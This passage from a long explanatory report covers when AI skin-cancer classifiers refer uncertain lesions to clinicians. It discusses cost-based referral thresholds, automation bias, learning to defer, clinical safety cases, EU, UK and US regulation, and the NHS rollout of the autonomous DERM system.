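| Agreement with the label (Cohen's kappa) | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Agreement among dermatologists (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.275 | 0.456 |
| Melanomas recognised | 31 of 58 | 9 of 10 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

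kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the difficult images, kappa is (0.296 − 0.231) / (1 − 0.231), or about 0.08, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The dermatologists' majority diagnosis matched the labels on these images only slightly more often than the same diagnoses assigned at random would have.

Dermatologists may do better than this on referred lesions. Cino and colleagues chose images on which the networks disagreed with the label, so mislabelled images were more likely to be chosen. Suppose 1% of the 25,331 labels were wrong, or about 253. If all five networks gave the same true diagnosis for 200 of those images, mislabelled images would make up 24% of the 823. Dermatologists who diagnosed them correctly would also be marked wrong.

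Cino and colleagues consider label errors an unlikely explanation. They could trace the source of the label for 254 of the 823 difficult images, and histopathology had confirmed 245 of those labels. That makes gross errors less likely, but most of the labels remain unchecked, and pathologists disagree about many difficult lesions. The low agreement among the dermatologists is better evidence that the images were difficult, because the dermatologists should have agreed with one another if most of the images had shown clear-cut lesions with wrong labels.

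The difficult images that the dermatologists had judged too poor in quality can't explain the low score, because the comparison excluded them. The abstract nevertheless lists image quality as a primary cause of the errors.

The choice of images also rules out a fair comparison between dermatologists and networks. Cino and colleagues selected difficult images that the networks had classified wrongly and controls that they had classified correctly. The six dermatologists recognised 31 of the 58 melanomas among the difficult images, which is poor for experts, but the networks recognised none. The dermatologists also mistook 33 of the other 94 difficult lesions for melanomas.

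Cino and colleagues also selected images that the networks had misclassified, rather than images with low-confidence predictions. Their 190 images therefore probably differ from those a program would refer, because they include errors made with high confidence and omit images classified correctly but with low confidence. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that doctors are as accurate on lesions that are difficult for networks as on other lesions.

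### Replacing uncertain predictions with clinicians' answers

Ajabani et al. (2025), in *Enhancing skin lesion classification*, came closer to testing referral. They trained networks on the 2019 and 2020 ISIC images and compared them with 69 medical professionals on 150 dermoscopy images from the Barcelona collection. They then replaced the network's least certain outputs with the professionals' answers.

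To choose those outputs, they sorted the 150 images by the network's score. The network classified the quarter with the highest scores and the quarter with the lowest, and people classified the half in between, so coverage was 50%. For each image in the middle half, a computer picked one professional's answer at random, and it repeated this 1,000 times to average out the effect of the random choice.

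The network's AUC was 0.917 on the half it kept and only 0.664 on the middle half, which it passed on. The professionals also did worse on the middle half than on the rest, mainly because they missed more of the malignant lesions. But, as referral requires, they clearly outperformed the network there, while the network did slightly better on the half it kept.

It also contradicts Mobiny and colleagues' assumption that dermatologists are as accurate on referred lesions as on others. Even a small drop in accuracy can matter. In the earlier cohort of 10,000 lesions, the clinician's break-even sensitivity was 80%. Experienced dermatologists had a pooled sensitivity of 85.7%, so a fall of six percentage points on the referred melanomas would cancel the benefit.

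The abstract reports that the hybrid had a true positive rate (sensitivity) of 0.782 and a false positive rate (1 minus specificity) of 0.182. These figures come from different threshold settings.

| Comparison | Professionals | Network alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate at about the same false positive rate | 0.765 | 0.694 | 0.782 |
| False positive rate at about the same true positive rate | 0.196 | 0.320 | 0.182 |

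About 30% of the 150 images, or roughly 45, were malignant. The hybrid therefore found about four more malignant lesions than the network alone, but less than one more than the professionals alone. Its main advantage over using professionals alone was that they had to read only half of the images.

The hybrid had a lower AUC than the network, 0.772 against 0.822. Using people's answers for the half of lesions the network was most certain about instead gave 0.798, so choosing by AUC alone would mean referring the wrong lesions. The hybrid's AUC was probably lower because people answered only yes or no, whereas the network gave a graded score. A cancer that someone wrongly calls benign therefore ranks below almost every benign lesion. The hybrid outperformed the network only at false positive rates between 0.17 and 0.4, a range that includes the professionals' rate.

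Several features of the study make the size of the benefit uncertain. Ajabani et al. set the cut-offs by rank on the 150 test images themselves. They didn't use the labels, so this is less serious than tuning the cut-offs to the right answers, but a clinic would need fixed scores that also work on its next patients. They also chose the network partly for its results on these images, where it had the highest AUC of the 16 they trained. Its AUC on the 2020 challenge's test set was 0.897, compared with the winner's 0.949, and a better network might leave less for people to correct.

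The human answers also came from a checklist rather than ordinary diagnosis. Participants checked each image for asymmetry, an irregular pigment network and blue-white structures, and the researchers counted a lesion as malignant if a participant reported at least two of the three. An experienced dermatologist might have done better without the checklist. Like the doctors in the ovarian tumour study by Konuk and colleagues, the professionals had not read these images as a queue of difficult cases.

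### What a clinician can add to the image

All of these readers worked from images. A clinician who sees a referred patient can gather information that the program didn't have, and this may matter more than reading the image better. In Cochrane's pooled results, sensitivity was 92% for clinicians who saw the patient and 81% for those who saw only images.

The patient can tell the clinician whether the lesion is new, has grown or has bled. The clinician can feel whether it is raised or firm, and check whether it looks different from the patient's other moles (the ugly duckling sign). Dermatologists in the study by Cino and colleagues judged 18 of the 270 images too blurred or poor to diagnose, but in a clinic, retaking the photograph would solve the problem for most of these.

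Adding information can make a program less accurate. PanDerm's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 66.3% when Anriot's team added ordinary photographs and patient data. McNulty quotes the researchers' explanation that the photographs in the test were taken from further away than those used in training. They say human readers, by contrast, benefit from clinical context.

A clinician who remains unsure can choose follow-up, biopsy or confocal microscopy, which images cells in living skin. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, Cartocci, Luschi and colleagues (2025) asked 157 dermatologists and trainees to choose between these options and to diagnose dermoscopy images of pigmented lesions on the face, where early melanoma is especially hard to recognise.

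| Participants' own rating | Accuracy, melanoma or not |
|---|---|
| Confident in the diagnosis | 78.1% |
| Not confident | 61.4% |
| Easy case | 82.3% |
| Difficult case | 62.9% |

Experience hardly affected accuracy on these lesions. Participants with more than eight years of dermoscopy experience were right 71.1% of the time, and those with one to four years were right 71.5% of the time. Sending a difficult facial lesion to a more senior reader may therefore achieve little if that reader has only the same image.

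The participants partly made up for their doubt by tending to recommend biopsy for lesions they found difficult and follow-up for those they found easy. A doctor who removes a lesion they think is probably harmless still catches the cancer if it turns out to be melanoma, even though their diagnosis was wrong. Studies that force clinicians to choose a diagnosis can therefore underestimate how many melanomas they would catch.

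Each of these options has drawbacks. Biopsy leaves a scar and adds to the laboratory's work, and follow-up delays treatment if the lesion is a melanoma. According to earlier work cited by Cartocci and colleagues, confocal microscopy raises sensitivity for facial lesions from about 61% to 80% but lowers specificity from 92% to 81%, and few centres have it. If a clinic biopsied every referred lesion, it would miss no referred melanomas, but in the cohort of 10,000 it would biopsy 1,900 harmless lesions to find 100 melanomas.

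### Seeing the program's answer

A clinic also has to decide whether the clinician should see the program's answer for a referred lesion. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, describe automation bias, the tendency to give a computer's suggestion more weight than other information. This bias is especially risky on referred lesions, because the program's answers are less reliable there.

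Good advice helps clinicians on average. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) asked 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, to diagnose images of pigmented lesions. Each person gave a diagnosis, saw a network's output and then answered again. When the output was a probability for each of seven diagnoses, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Neither a single probability of malignancy nor a set of similar images with known diagnoses improved their answers.

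The least experienced people benefited most. Experts with more than ten years' experience gained 13.4 percentage points on lesions where they had been unsure of their first answer, but nothing where they had been confident. The researchers inferred confidence from how quickly people answered. In Winkler's clinical study, dermatologists who saw a program's result caught all 38 melanomas and had a specificity of 83.7%. Their sensitivity and specificity were both higher than without it. The counts in the review by Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues also give a sensitivity of 100%; the 91.9% stated in its text is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

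Tschandl and colleagues then tested the effect of bad advice by altering the network's output for 155 of the participants. Where the network had favoured the right diagnosis, they switched its probabilities to favour a random wrong one. The median participant had gained 9.5 percentage points with the genuine output, but did 6.3 points worse with the altered output than with no advice. Every experience group did worse, including the experts.

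These participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing the network's. Asking clinicians to record an opinion first is therefore not enough to protect them from bad advice, though it lets a clinic see how often they change a correct answer. Clinicians who see the network's answer before examining the lesion might be influenced even more, but this experiment didn't test that.

The effect may be smaller on cases where the program is uncertain. The altered advice looked as confident as the genuine advice, and participants were more likely to change their minds when the network rated its first choice far above their own. A program's probabilities for a referred lesion would usually be closer together. But clinicians are also likely to be less sure about these lesions, and participants changed 37.5% of the diagnoses they were unsure about, compared with 14.7% of those they were confident about.

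A hypothetical calculation shows how the same advice can help on easy lesions and do harm on referred ones. Suppose a clinician is right about 80% of lesions in both groups and makes errors independently of the program. When the two disagree about whether a lesion is benign or malignant, the clinician adopts the program's answer half the time.

| | Easy lesions | Referred lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Program's accuracy | 95% | 70% |
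| Clinician's accuracy before seeing the answer | 80% | 80% |
| Clinician's errors corrected | 9.5% | 7% |
| Clinician's correct answers lost | 2% | 12% |
| Clinician's accuracy afterwards | 87.5% | 75% |

Clinicians who see a program's output tend to move towards its level of accuracy. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, the 2025 paper that introduced PanDerm, 41 clinicians improved from 69% to 80% with PanDerm's help, while PanDerm alone scored 81%. Tschandl's participants reached 77.0% with help, close to the network's own average of 77.7% across the seven diagnoses, although the mix of images may have differed. This is welcome when the program is better than the clinician, but on referred lesions it would undermine the reason for asking a clinician.

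A clinic could avoid the problem by telling clinicians that the program's diagnosis is uncertain without showing them the diagnosis. It could also present the uncertainty more clearly. Cao and colleagues tested this with members of the public, who judged 15 ISIC images with help from a network that classified 12 of them correctly. Showing a calibrated probability didn't help people decide when to rely on the network. Expressing the same figure as a frequency, such as the number of similar cases out of 100 that would be cancer, helped somewhat, though dermatologists may respond differently.

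### Learning to defer

The referral rules described so far depend only on the program's own confidence. A clinician may be no better than the program on the lesions where the program is least confident, and much better on some where it is moderately confident. Learning to defer is meant to account for this by training the program on human answers as well as correct diagnoses. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a classifier and a referral rule learn together.

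Let r be 1 if the program refers a lesion and 0 if it keeps it. Training aims to minimise the average of:

(1 − r) × (1 if the program is wrong, otherwise 0) + r × (1 if the clinician is wrong, otherwise 0)

This average is the joint error rate. It is lowest if the program refers a lesion whenever the clinician is more likely than the program to be right about it. A network can't learn directly from error counts because they change in jumps, so researchers replace them with a smooth penalty that leads to the same rule.

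In the next table, a program can refer two of four lesions.

| Lesion | Program's chance of being right | Clinician's chance of being right | Gain from referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.95 | +0.20 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.97 | +0.07 |

If the program keeps all four lesions, the expected number of errors is 1.05. If it follows an ordinary confidence rule and refers A and B, the two it is least certain about, the number rises to 1.15. Referring C and D instead lowers it to 0.78. If the lesions that are hardest for networks are also very hard for dermatologists, as the study by Cino and colleagues suggests, a confidence rule could waste many referrals on lesions like A and B. Some patients with such lesions might still need a biopsy, which this calculation doesn't include.

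Researchers have tested learning to defer on dermoscopy images, but with simulated clinicians. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) uses a second network, with 74% accuracy on HAM10000, as the expert. The paper's training method predicted this expert's errors more accurately than an earlier method. However, the expert network received the patient's age and sex as well as the image. It also received the "diagnosis type", which in HAM10000 records how the diagnosis was confirmed, and a clinician looking at a new lesion could not know this.

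*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extends the method to several experts, so that a program could send each lesion to the most suitable one. One of its simulated dermatologists specialises in melanoma, with a 75% chance of being right about a melanoma and a 15% chance for other diagnoses. Others are right 80% of the time on every diagnosis. These chances depend only on the diagnosis, so the simulated specialist is as likely to miss an obvious melanoma as a subtle one. Real dermatologists make more of their errors on difficult images, often the same ones that networks get wrong, and a simulation that leaves this out will probably make referral look more useful than it is.

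Training on real clinicians would require their answers for many images. ISIC supplies a diagnosis for each training image but usually not several doctors' first impressions. The answers would also have to come from doctors like those who will receive the referrals, because a rule fitted to specialists' errors could send a first-year trainee lesions that the program would have classified better. Collections like the one Anriot's team used, with answers from many physicians at known levels of experience, would be a good place to start.

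Zhang and colleagues point out that learning to defer is also limited because it gives the whole decision to either the program or the clinician. A related approach, learning to complement, combines their answers, but most versions ignore the cost of the clinician's time. Zhang and colleagues propose a system that can either defer or combine answers. It would still need testing on lesions that clinicians examine in person, because the methods tested on skin images so far only predict how an expert will read a photograph.

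## Which cases should be referred, and what must a safety case show?

Whether a program should refer a lesion depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do and how much a clinician's time is worth. A clinic that puts numbers on these can calculate which lesions to refer. The clinic must then show that the program and clinicians together are safe for its own patients.

### A referral rule based on costs

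Suppose a missed melanoma carries a penalty of 1,000, a false alarm 20 and a referral 2. Only the ratios affect the result, and they make a missed melanoma as bad as 50 false alarms or 500 referrals. Suppose too that the clinician is always right, so the penalty for a referral is never more than 2.

For a lesion with melanoma probability p, the expected costs are:

- discharging the patient: 1,000 × p
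- calling the lesion melanoma: 20 × (1 − p)
- referring the lesion: 2

Discharge is cheapest when 1,000p is less than 2, which means a probability below 0.002. Calling the lesion melanoma is cheapest when 20(1 − p) is less than 2, which means a probability above 0.90. The program should refer every lesion in between. If M is the cost of a missed melanoma, F of a false alarm and R of a referral, the two cut-offs are:

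lower cut-off = R / M

upper cut-off = 1 − R / F

Chow's rule is the special case in which both kinds of error cost 1. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule as refusing when c ≤ p ≤ 1 − c, where c is the cost of a refusal. The melanoma costs give the same upper cut-off as the first section's example, where c was 0.1, but a lower cut-off 50 times smaller.

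The result depends heavily on costs that nobody can measure precisely. If a missed melanoma cost 5,000, the lower cut-off would fall to 0.0004. If a referral cost 10, the band would run from 0.01 to 0.5. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) acknowledge in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* that the cost of refusing is hard to set and depends on context.

Choosing a coverage target still implicitly sets a cost for referral. Pugnana and Ruggieri cite a proof by Franc and Průša that minimising cost is equivalent to trading risk against coverage. If a clinic has room only for lesions with a melanoma probability above 0.005, it is acting as if a referral cost 5 instead of 2.

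### Adding the clinician's errors

Real clinicians miss some melanomas and raise some false alarms. If s is the clinician's sensitivity on referred lesions and t the specificity, the expected cost of a referral becomes:

R + p × (1 − s) × M + (1 − p) × (1 − t) × F

Ruggieri and Pugnana describe the same structure in learning to defer, where a human decision can carry a cost even when it is right, because asking takes time. Comparing this cost with the other two gives new cut-offs:

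lower cut-off = (R + (1 − t)F) / (sM + (1 − t)F)

upper cut-off = (tF − R) / (tF + (1 − s)M)

The table applies them to four clinicians. The third has the pooled accuracy that Chen and colleagues found for experienced dermatologists using dermoscopy, and the other three are hypothetical.

| Clinician's sensitivity | Clinician's specificity | Lower cut-off | Upper cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.002 | 0.90 |
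| 95% | 90% | 0.004 | 0.24 |
| 85.7% | 81.3% | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.012 | 0.03 |

The referral band shrinks from both ends, but the upper cut-off moves much further. For a lesion with a melanoma probability of 0.5, calling it melanoma has an expected loss of 10, while referring it to the experienced dermatologist has an expected loss of about 75, nearly all from the chance that the dermatologist misses a melanoma. At a probability of 0.005, the expected loss is 5 for discharge and about 6.4 for referral, with most of the referral loss coming from possible false alarms.

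The band disappears altogether if the clinician is poor enough. Referral is worthwhile for at least some lesions only if:

s + t − 1 > R × (1/M + 1/F)

With the costs above, the right-hand side is 0.102. A clinician with 50% sensitivity and 60% specificity scores 0.10, so on these figures the program should not consult that clinician about any lesion.

These formulas use the same sensitivity and specificity for every referred lesion. But a melanoma to which the program gives a low probability may also look harmless to the clinician. Lower sensitivity on such lesions raises the lower cut-off, so more patients would fall below it and be discharged. That is a reason to look for a better reader or a better test, such as a second photograph some months later, before deciding to discharge them.

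### Why entropy refers the wrong lesions

Entropy is symmetric around 0.5, so it gives lesions with melanoma probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 the same uncertainty, 0.29 bits, even though the consequences of misclassifying them are very different. The next table compares the cost rule, assuming a perfect clinician, with a rule that refers lesions with an entropy above 0.5 bits.

| Melanoma probability | Cost of discharge | Cost of "melanoma" | Cost of referral | Cost rule | Entropy (bits) | Entropy rule |
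|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 20 | 2 | Discharge | 0.01 | Discharge |
| 0.01 | 10 | 19.8 | 2 | Refer | 0.08 | Discharge |
| 0.05 | 50 | 19 | 2 | Refer | 0.29 | Discharge |
| 0.50 | 500 | 10 | 2 | Refer | 1.00 | Refer |
| 0.95 | 950 | 1 | 2 | Melanoma | 0.29 | Melanoma |

The entropy rule refers only lesions with a melanoma probability between about 0.11 and 0.89. It treats a lesion with a probability of 0.05 as confidently benign, although one in 20 such lesions is a melanoma. Among 1,000 of these lesions, it would leave 50 melanomas unreferred, while the cost rule would refer all 1,000.

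A much stricter entropy cut-off, about 0.02 bits, would refer lesions with a melanoma probability between 0.002 and 0.998, including many that the program could confidently call melanoma. A clinic can avoid referring those confident cases by setting its cut-offs on the melanoma probability instead.

### Getting the probabilities right

A cut-off of 0.002 needs unusually accurate probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which no real classifier has. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed poorly when the probability estimates were very inaccurate.

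McKenna and Carse argued that the accuracy of a probability estimate matters only where it could change a decision. If the clinician made no errors, the program would refer a lesion whether its probability of melanoma was 0.05 or 0.5, so confusing those two values would not affect the decision. Mistaking 0.01 for 0.001 is a serious error, because the program would then discharge a lesion it should refer.

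Training methods can shift the probabilities by far more than that. If each melanoma counts as much as 55 benign lesions during training, as in the weighting described for the ISIC 2020 data, the network's predicted odds of melanoma will in theory be about 55 times too high. A true probability of 0.002 would then appear as a score of about 0.10. A clinic that applied the 0.002 cut-off to the raw scores would refer nearly every patient.

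Developers can also choose a pair of thresholds without using probabilities, by trying different pairs on labelled cases, adding up the penalties for the resulting errors and referrals, and keeping the pair with the lowest total. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* reports that this method outperformed Chow's rule on real datasets. The method still needs many labelled melanomas, especially ones with low scores. With too few, the thresholds will vary by chance, as they did in the thyroid study by Sadib and colleagues.

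### Only benign verdicts are automatic

The upper cut-off matters less in a clinic than in the formula. A program can't remove a lesion, and the guideline by Garbe and colleagues requires histopathology whenever a doctor suspects melanoma. Patients whose lesions the program classifies as melanoma therefore see a clinician anyway, perhaps more urgently than those whose lesions it refers as uncertain. A patient goes home without seeing a clinician only when the program classifies the lesion as benign.

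In that case, the program discharges only patients below the lower cut-off and sends everyone else to a clinician. In the earlier cohort of 10,000 lesions, the program referred 2,000 and called 485 melanoma, so clinicians would see all 2,485.

The upper cut-off can still help a clinic decide when a clinician may overrule the program. For the experienced dermatologist in the table, it was 0.09. Above that probability, on these figures, it is better to do the biopsy than to let the dermatologist cancel it. This assumes the dermatologist ignores the program's score. Someone who considered both the score and the patient's history might do better than either rule.

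A low average risk among discharged patients doesn't prove that the cut-off is low enough. In the cohort, 10 of the 7,515 lesions called benign were melanomas, an average risk of 0.0013. Suppose seven of the 10 were among the 515 highest-scoring lesions in that group, giving those lesions a risk of 0.014. Discharging those patients would have a cost of 7,000, while referring them to a perfect clinician would cost 1,030. The clinic should then lower its cut-off, even though the average risk for the whole group is below 0.002.

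### What a clinical safety case is

A clinical safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. England's National Health Service (NHS) has two standards for this work, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 for the organisations that use them.

According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a manufacturer must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. This officer, who must be a registered health or care professional, reviews the risks and signs off the system. DCB0129 requires a hazard log and a clinical safety case report, according to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*. Medical device makers keep a separate risk management file, mainly for regulators, under the international standard ISO 14971.

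For a melanoma program, the most important entry in the hazard log would be discharging a patient who has melanoma. Possible causes include a wrong classification made with high confidence, a blurred photograph or an image filed under the wrong name. The log would list the controls for each cause, such as an image-quality check, and the risk that remains. The safety case report would then present the argument that this risk is acceptable.

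Health and care bodies are only required to "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, according to the supporting document for NHS England's 2026 consultation. NHS England nevertheless calls the standards mandatory in the consultation. Newer laws allow future versions to require compliance, including from IT suppliers.

The standards also contain little about AI. In 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. Participants found that the standards did not cover AI adequately and wanted stronger monitoring after a system goes into use. The consultation covers whether the guidance should extend to AI and whether the standards should apply to medical devices. For now, a clinic has a format for its safety case but has to work out for itself what it must prove about a melanoma referral system.

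### Five claims and their evidence

For a program that classifies some lesions and refers the rest, the safety case needs at least five claims.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The program's errors are concentrated among its low-confidence cases | A risk-coverage curve for patients like the clinic's own, with missed melanomas counted separately |
| The program confidently calls few melanomas benign | The number of melanomas among discharged patients, with an upper confidence limit |
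| Clinicians do better than the program on referred cases | The accuracy of the clinicians who will take the referrals, measured on those lesions |
| Clinicians have time for the referrals | Expected referrals per week, available appointments and waiting times |
| Performance holds at this site, and the clinic monitors it | A local test before launch, regular audits and agreed limits for suspending the program |

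If any one of the claims is false, the system can be unsafe even if the others are true. For example, referral can remove most of a program's errors but few of its missed melanomas, as happened with one of Kim's networks. The first claim would then be true, but the second might be false.

The second claim needs the most data. If a clinic follows 1,500 discharged patients and finds no melanomas, it can be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.002. If it finds any, it needs more patients. With 10 melanomas among 7,515 discharged patients, the upper 95% confidence limit is about 0.0023, so even the whole cohort is too small to show that the average risk is below 0.002. The clinic also has to learn the true diagnoses of patients who never had a biopsy, either by examining them again or by checking cancer records for several years.

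A manufacturer's own tests can supply much of the evidence for the first two claims, but the other three depend on the clinic. Published results for experienced dermatologists can't support the third claim if junior doctors will take the referrals.

A small shortage of appointments can soon undermine the fourth claim. Spread over 50 weeks, the cohort's 2,485 lesions come to about 50 a week. If clinicians can see only 45, the backlog after a year will be about 235 patients, more than five weeks' work. The harms of referral then include those caused by delay. The clinic may be tempted to shorten the queue by raising the discharge cut-off, which would weaken the second claim.

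For the fifth claim, ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, suggests asking whether a system "is being used safely, here, by these people, for this purpose". A test at launch can't establish that permanently, because cameras, staff and patients change. Missed melanomas may also take months or years to be discovered, so the clinic needs faster warning signs. If the share of patients discharged rose from 75% to 85% in the week after a new camera arrived, the clinic could suspend automatic discharge without waiting to find out whether the program had missed a melanoma.

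### Human oversight in law

The European Union's AI Act classes medical AI as high-risk, and UK Human Rights Blog's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026) explains that developers must design high-risk systems for human oversight. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Being able to intervene is different from approving every result, so a clinic could argue that audits and the power to suspend the program are enough oversight for automatic discharge, although a regulator might disagree.

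These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments published in July 2026 set a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* lists medical devices among these products and gives the original date as August 2027.

The same amendments reduced the AI Act's requirements for machinery. Medical devices got no comparable exemption, so manufacturers will probably have to follow both the AI Act and the EU's medical device rules, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act omnibus provisional deal announced*. Orrick explains that the European Commission can limit this overlap where the device rules already contain equivalent requirements for AI.

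In the United States, federal law treats software that analyses medical images as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration authorises such products for specific uses, so the clinician's role depends partly on the authorised use. *AI in Healthcare*, a study for the Virginia General Assembly, describes wider US policy on healthcare AI as a patchwork of binding and non-binding rules. It recommends specific requirements for human involvement, which suggests that existing rules leave much about that involvement unclear.

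The UK may tighten its own rules. In September, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), which found that patients and the public consistently stressed human oversight. In October, the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations.

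UK Human Rights Blog argues that clinicians who supervise AI negligently should be liable, but that they should not become "liability sinks" who take the blame for all the harm it causes. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which represents doctors, agrees that clinicians should not answer for risks they can't realistically manage. A dermatologist who never sees a discharged patient's lesion can't correct the program's mistake, so the safety case should name who is responsible for automatic discharges.

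### How much should the program decide alone?

Some people want a clinician to check every case. Others want clinicians to check only the uncertain cases, or want the program to discharge low-risk patients and send everyone else to a clinician. The table applies each arrangement to the cohort of 10,000. It assumes the clinician has a sensitivity of 85.7% and a specificity of 81.3% on every group of lesions and doesn't see the program's answer. In the second row, the program's melanoma verdicts lead straight to a biopsy.

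| Arrangement | Lesions clinicians assess | Missed melanomas | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician decides every case | 10,000 | 29 | 1,833 |
| Clinician decides uncertain cases, program decides the rest | 2,000 | 24 | 750 |
| Program discharges low-risk cases, clinician decides the rest | 2,485 | 37 | 429 |

The second arrangement misses the fewest melanomas because clinicians can't overrule the program's melanoma diagnoses. In the third, they wrongly dismiss about 13 of the 90 melanomas that the program identified. Real clinicians would probably dismiss fewer, since many of these lesions would look suspicious to them too. In both arrangements, the same 10 melanomas are among patients whom no clinician sees.

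Compared with having a clinician decide every case, automatic discharge misses eight or nine more melanomas but avoids about 1,400 false alarms and 7,515 assessments. With the costs used in this section, those benefits outweigh the extra missed melanomas, and they would until the cost of a missed melanoma rose from 1,000 to about 5,000. Much of the disagreement about automatic discharge is about what that cost should be, and patients and doctors may reasonably choose different values.

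The best argument for having clinicians check every lesion is that they could use the program's answer as well as their own judgement, as dermatologists did successfully in Winkler's study. JCOTS, the Virginia commission behind the state's study, notes that healthcare has long relied on clinicians to catch computer errors. But checking may become a formality, because a clinician reviewing the cohort's 7,515 low-risk lesions would find only one melanoma in about 750, and it is hard to stay alert for that long. The Cambridge group warns that a person can remain responsible in name for a decision that the system has in practice already made.

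Shortages of doctors are the main argument for letting AI act alone. At a workshop described by Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, some participants wanted human oversight for safety, while others warned about the effects of requiring it. The workshop's report rates an algorithm that lets mammograms bypass human review as riskier than one that takes a measurement for a person to check. By that reasoning, a program that discharges patients automatically needs stronger evidence than one that only advises a dermatologist.

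A clinic can change its arrangement over time. The UK commission recommended staged authorisation, with close supervision at first, and compared it to learner drivers' L-plates. A melanoma program could begin by scoring every lesion while clinicians still examined every patient. The clinic would count the melanomas the program would have discharged, and allow automatic discharge only if the upper limit on the risk of discharging a melanoma was low enough. The clinic could start with the lowest scores, where a mistake is least likely, and raise the cut-off as evidence accumulated.

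## How does referral work in clinics today?

DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), a program from the London company Skin Analytics, already discharges some NHS patients without a dermatologist seeing them. In October 2026 the company announced that all 18 NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals) in South East England would adopt it from that autumn. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reports that the three-year rollout will cover another nine million people and that 25 English trusts already use DERM. DERM has a Class III CE mark, the highest European class for a medical device. Skin Analytics says no other AI has this certification for autonomous use.

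### From family doctor to discharge

A family doctor who suspects skin cancer refers the patient to an urgent pathway, which aims to diagnose cancer or rule it out within 28 days. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *West Middlesex University Hospital launches autonomous AI technology* describes one version, in which the patient fills in a medical history questionnaire and then attends an imaging appointment. There, a healthcare assistant, nurse or medical photographer takes pictures with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens.

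According to Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use* (2026), DERM first checks that each picture shows skin and is of the expected type. It then rejects pictures that are too dark or blurred and analyses the rest, usually in under 20 seconds. It uses only the images, so the patient's answers about age or changes in the lesion don't affect the result.

If DERM labels the lesion benign, the hospital can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway with advice to watch the lesion and return if it changes. For most other labels, a dermatologist reviews the images and medical history remotely and decides what happens next. Under the instructions, a "Pathway Responsible Owner" is responsible for decisions about patients' care, including decisions that no clinician reviews.

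### Risk instead of uncertainty

DERM divides cases by estimated risk. It has a separate threshold for each condition, and if a lesion exceeds several thresholds, DERM gives it the most serious label. Skin Analytics sets the standard thresholds to catch 95% of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas. The target is 90% for basal cell carcinoma, Bowen's disease (an early form of squamous cell carcinoma) and actinic keratosis.

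A lesion can therefore be labelled "possible melanoma" even if it is much more likely to be a mole. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lesion with a 95% chance of being a mole and a 5% chance of being a melanoma. The entropy rule in the previous section would discharge that patient. DERM's method is closer to the cost rule, which has a low cut-off for discharge.

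Uncertainty plays almost no part in referral. DERM rejects a case only when the pictures are unsuitable, and clinicians see no confidence score for the individual lesion. The words "possible" and "probable" in its labels depend on the diagnosis, not on the individual lesion. DERM uses "probable" for diagnoses where more than 30% of its positive calls are correct. If DERM rates a melanoma as low risk, nothing else in the program will send that patient to a dermatologist.

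### Lesions that DERM does not assess

Skin Analytics excludes patients under 18 and several kinds of lesion:

- open or ulcerated lesions, and those too large to photograph whole
- lesions under hair, tattoos or scars
- lesions under nails, in the eyes, on mucous membranes, on the palms or on the soles
- lesions that a doctor has already biopsied

DERM also doesn't look for rare cancers such as Merkel cell carcinoma. The hospital in the study by Earnshaw and colleagues excluded patients with four or more lesions.

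These exclusions affect many patients. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) cites company data in which about 25% of lesions on the urgent pathway were ineligible for DERM. Dermatologists assess these lesions, according to Skin Analytics' *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022). Some exclusions are sensible precautions, since PanDerm, the image model in an earlier section, missed many cancers on the hands and feet.

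### What dermatologists found when they checked

When hospitals began using DERM in 2020, dermatologists checked its benign classifications before anyone discharged the patient. This check, called a second read, provides the best evidence of what DERM would miss by itself.
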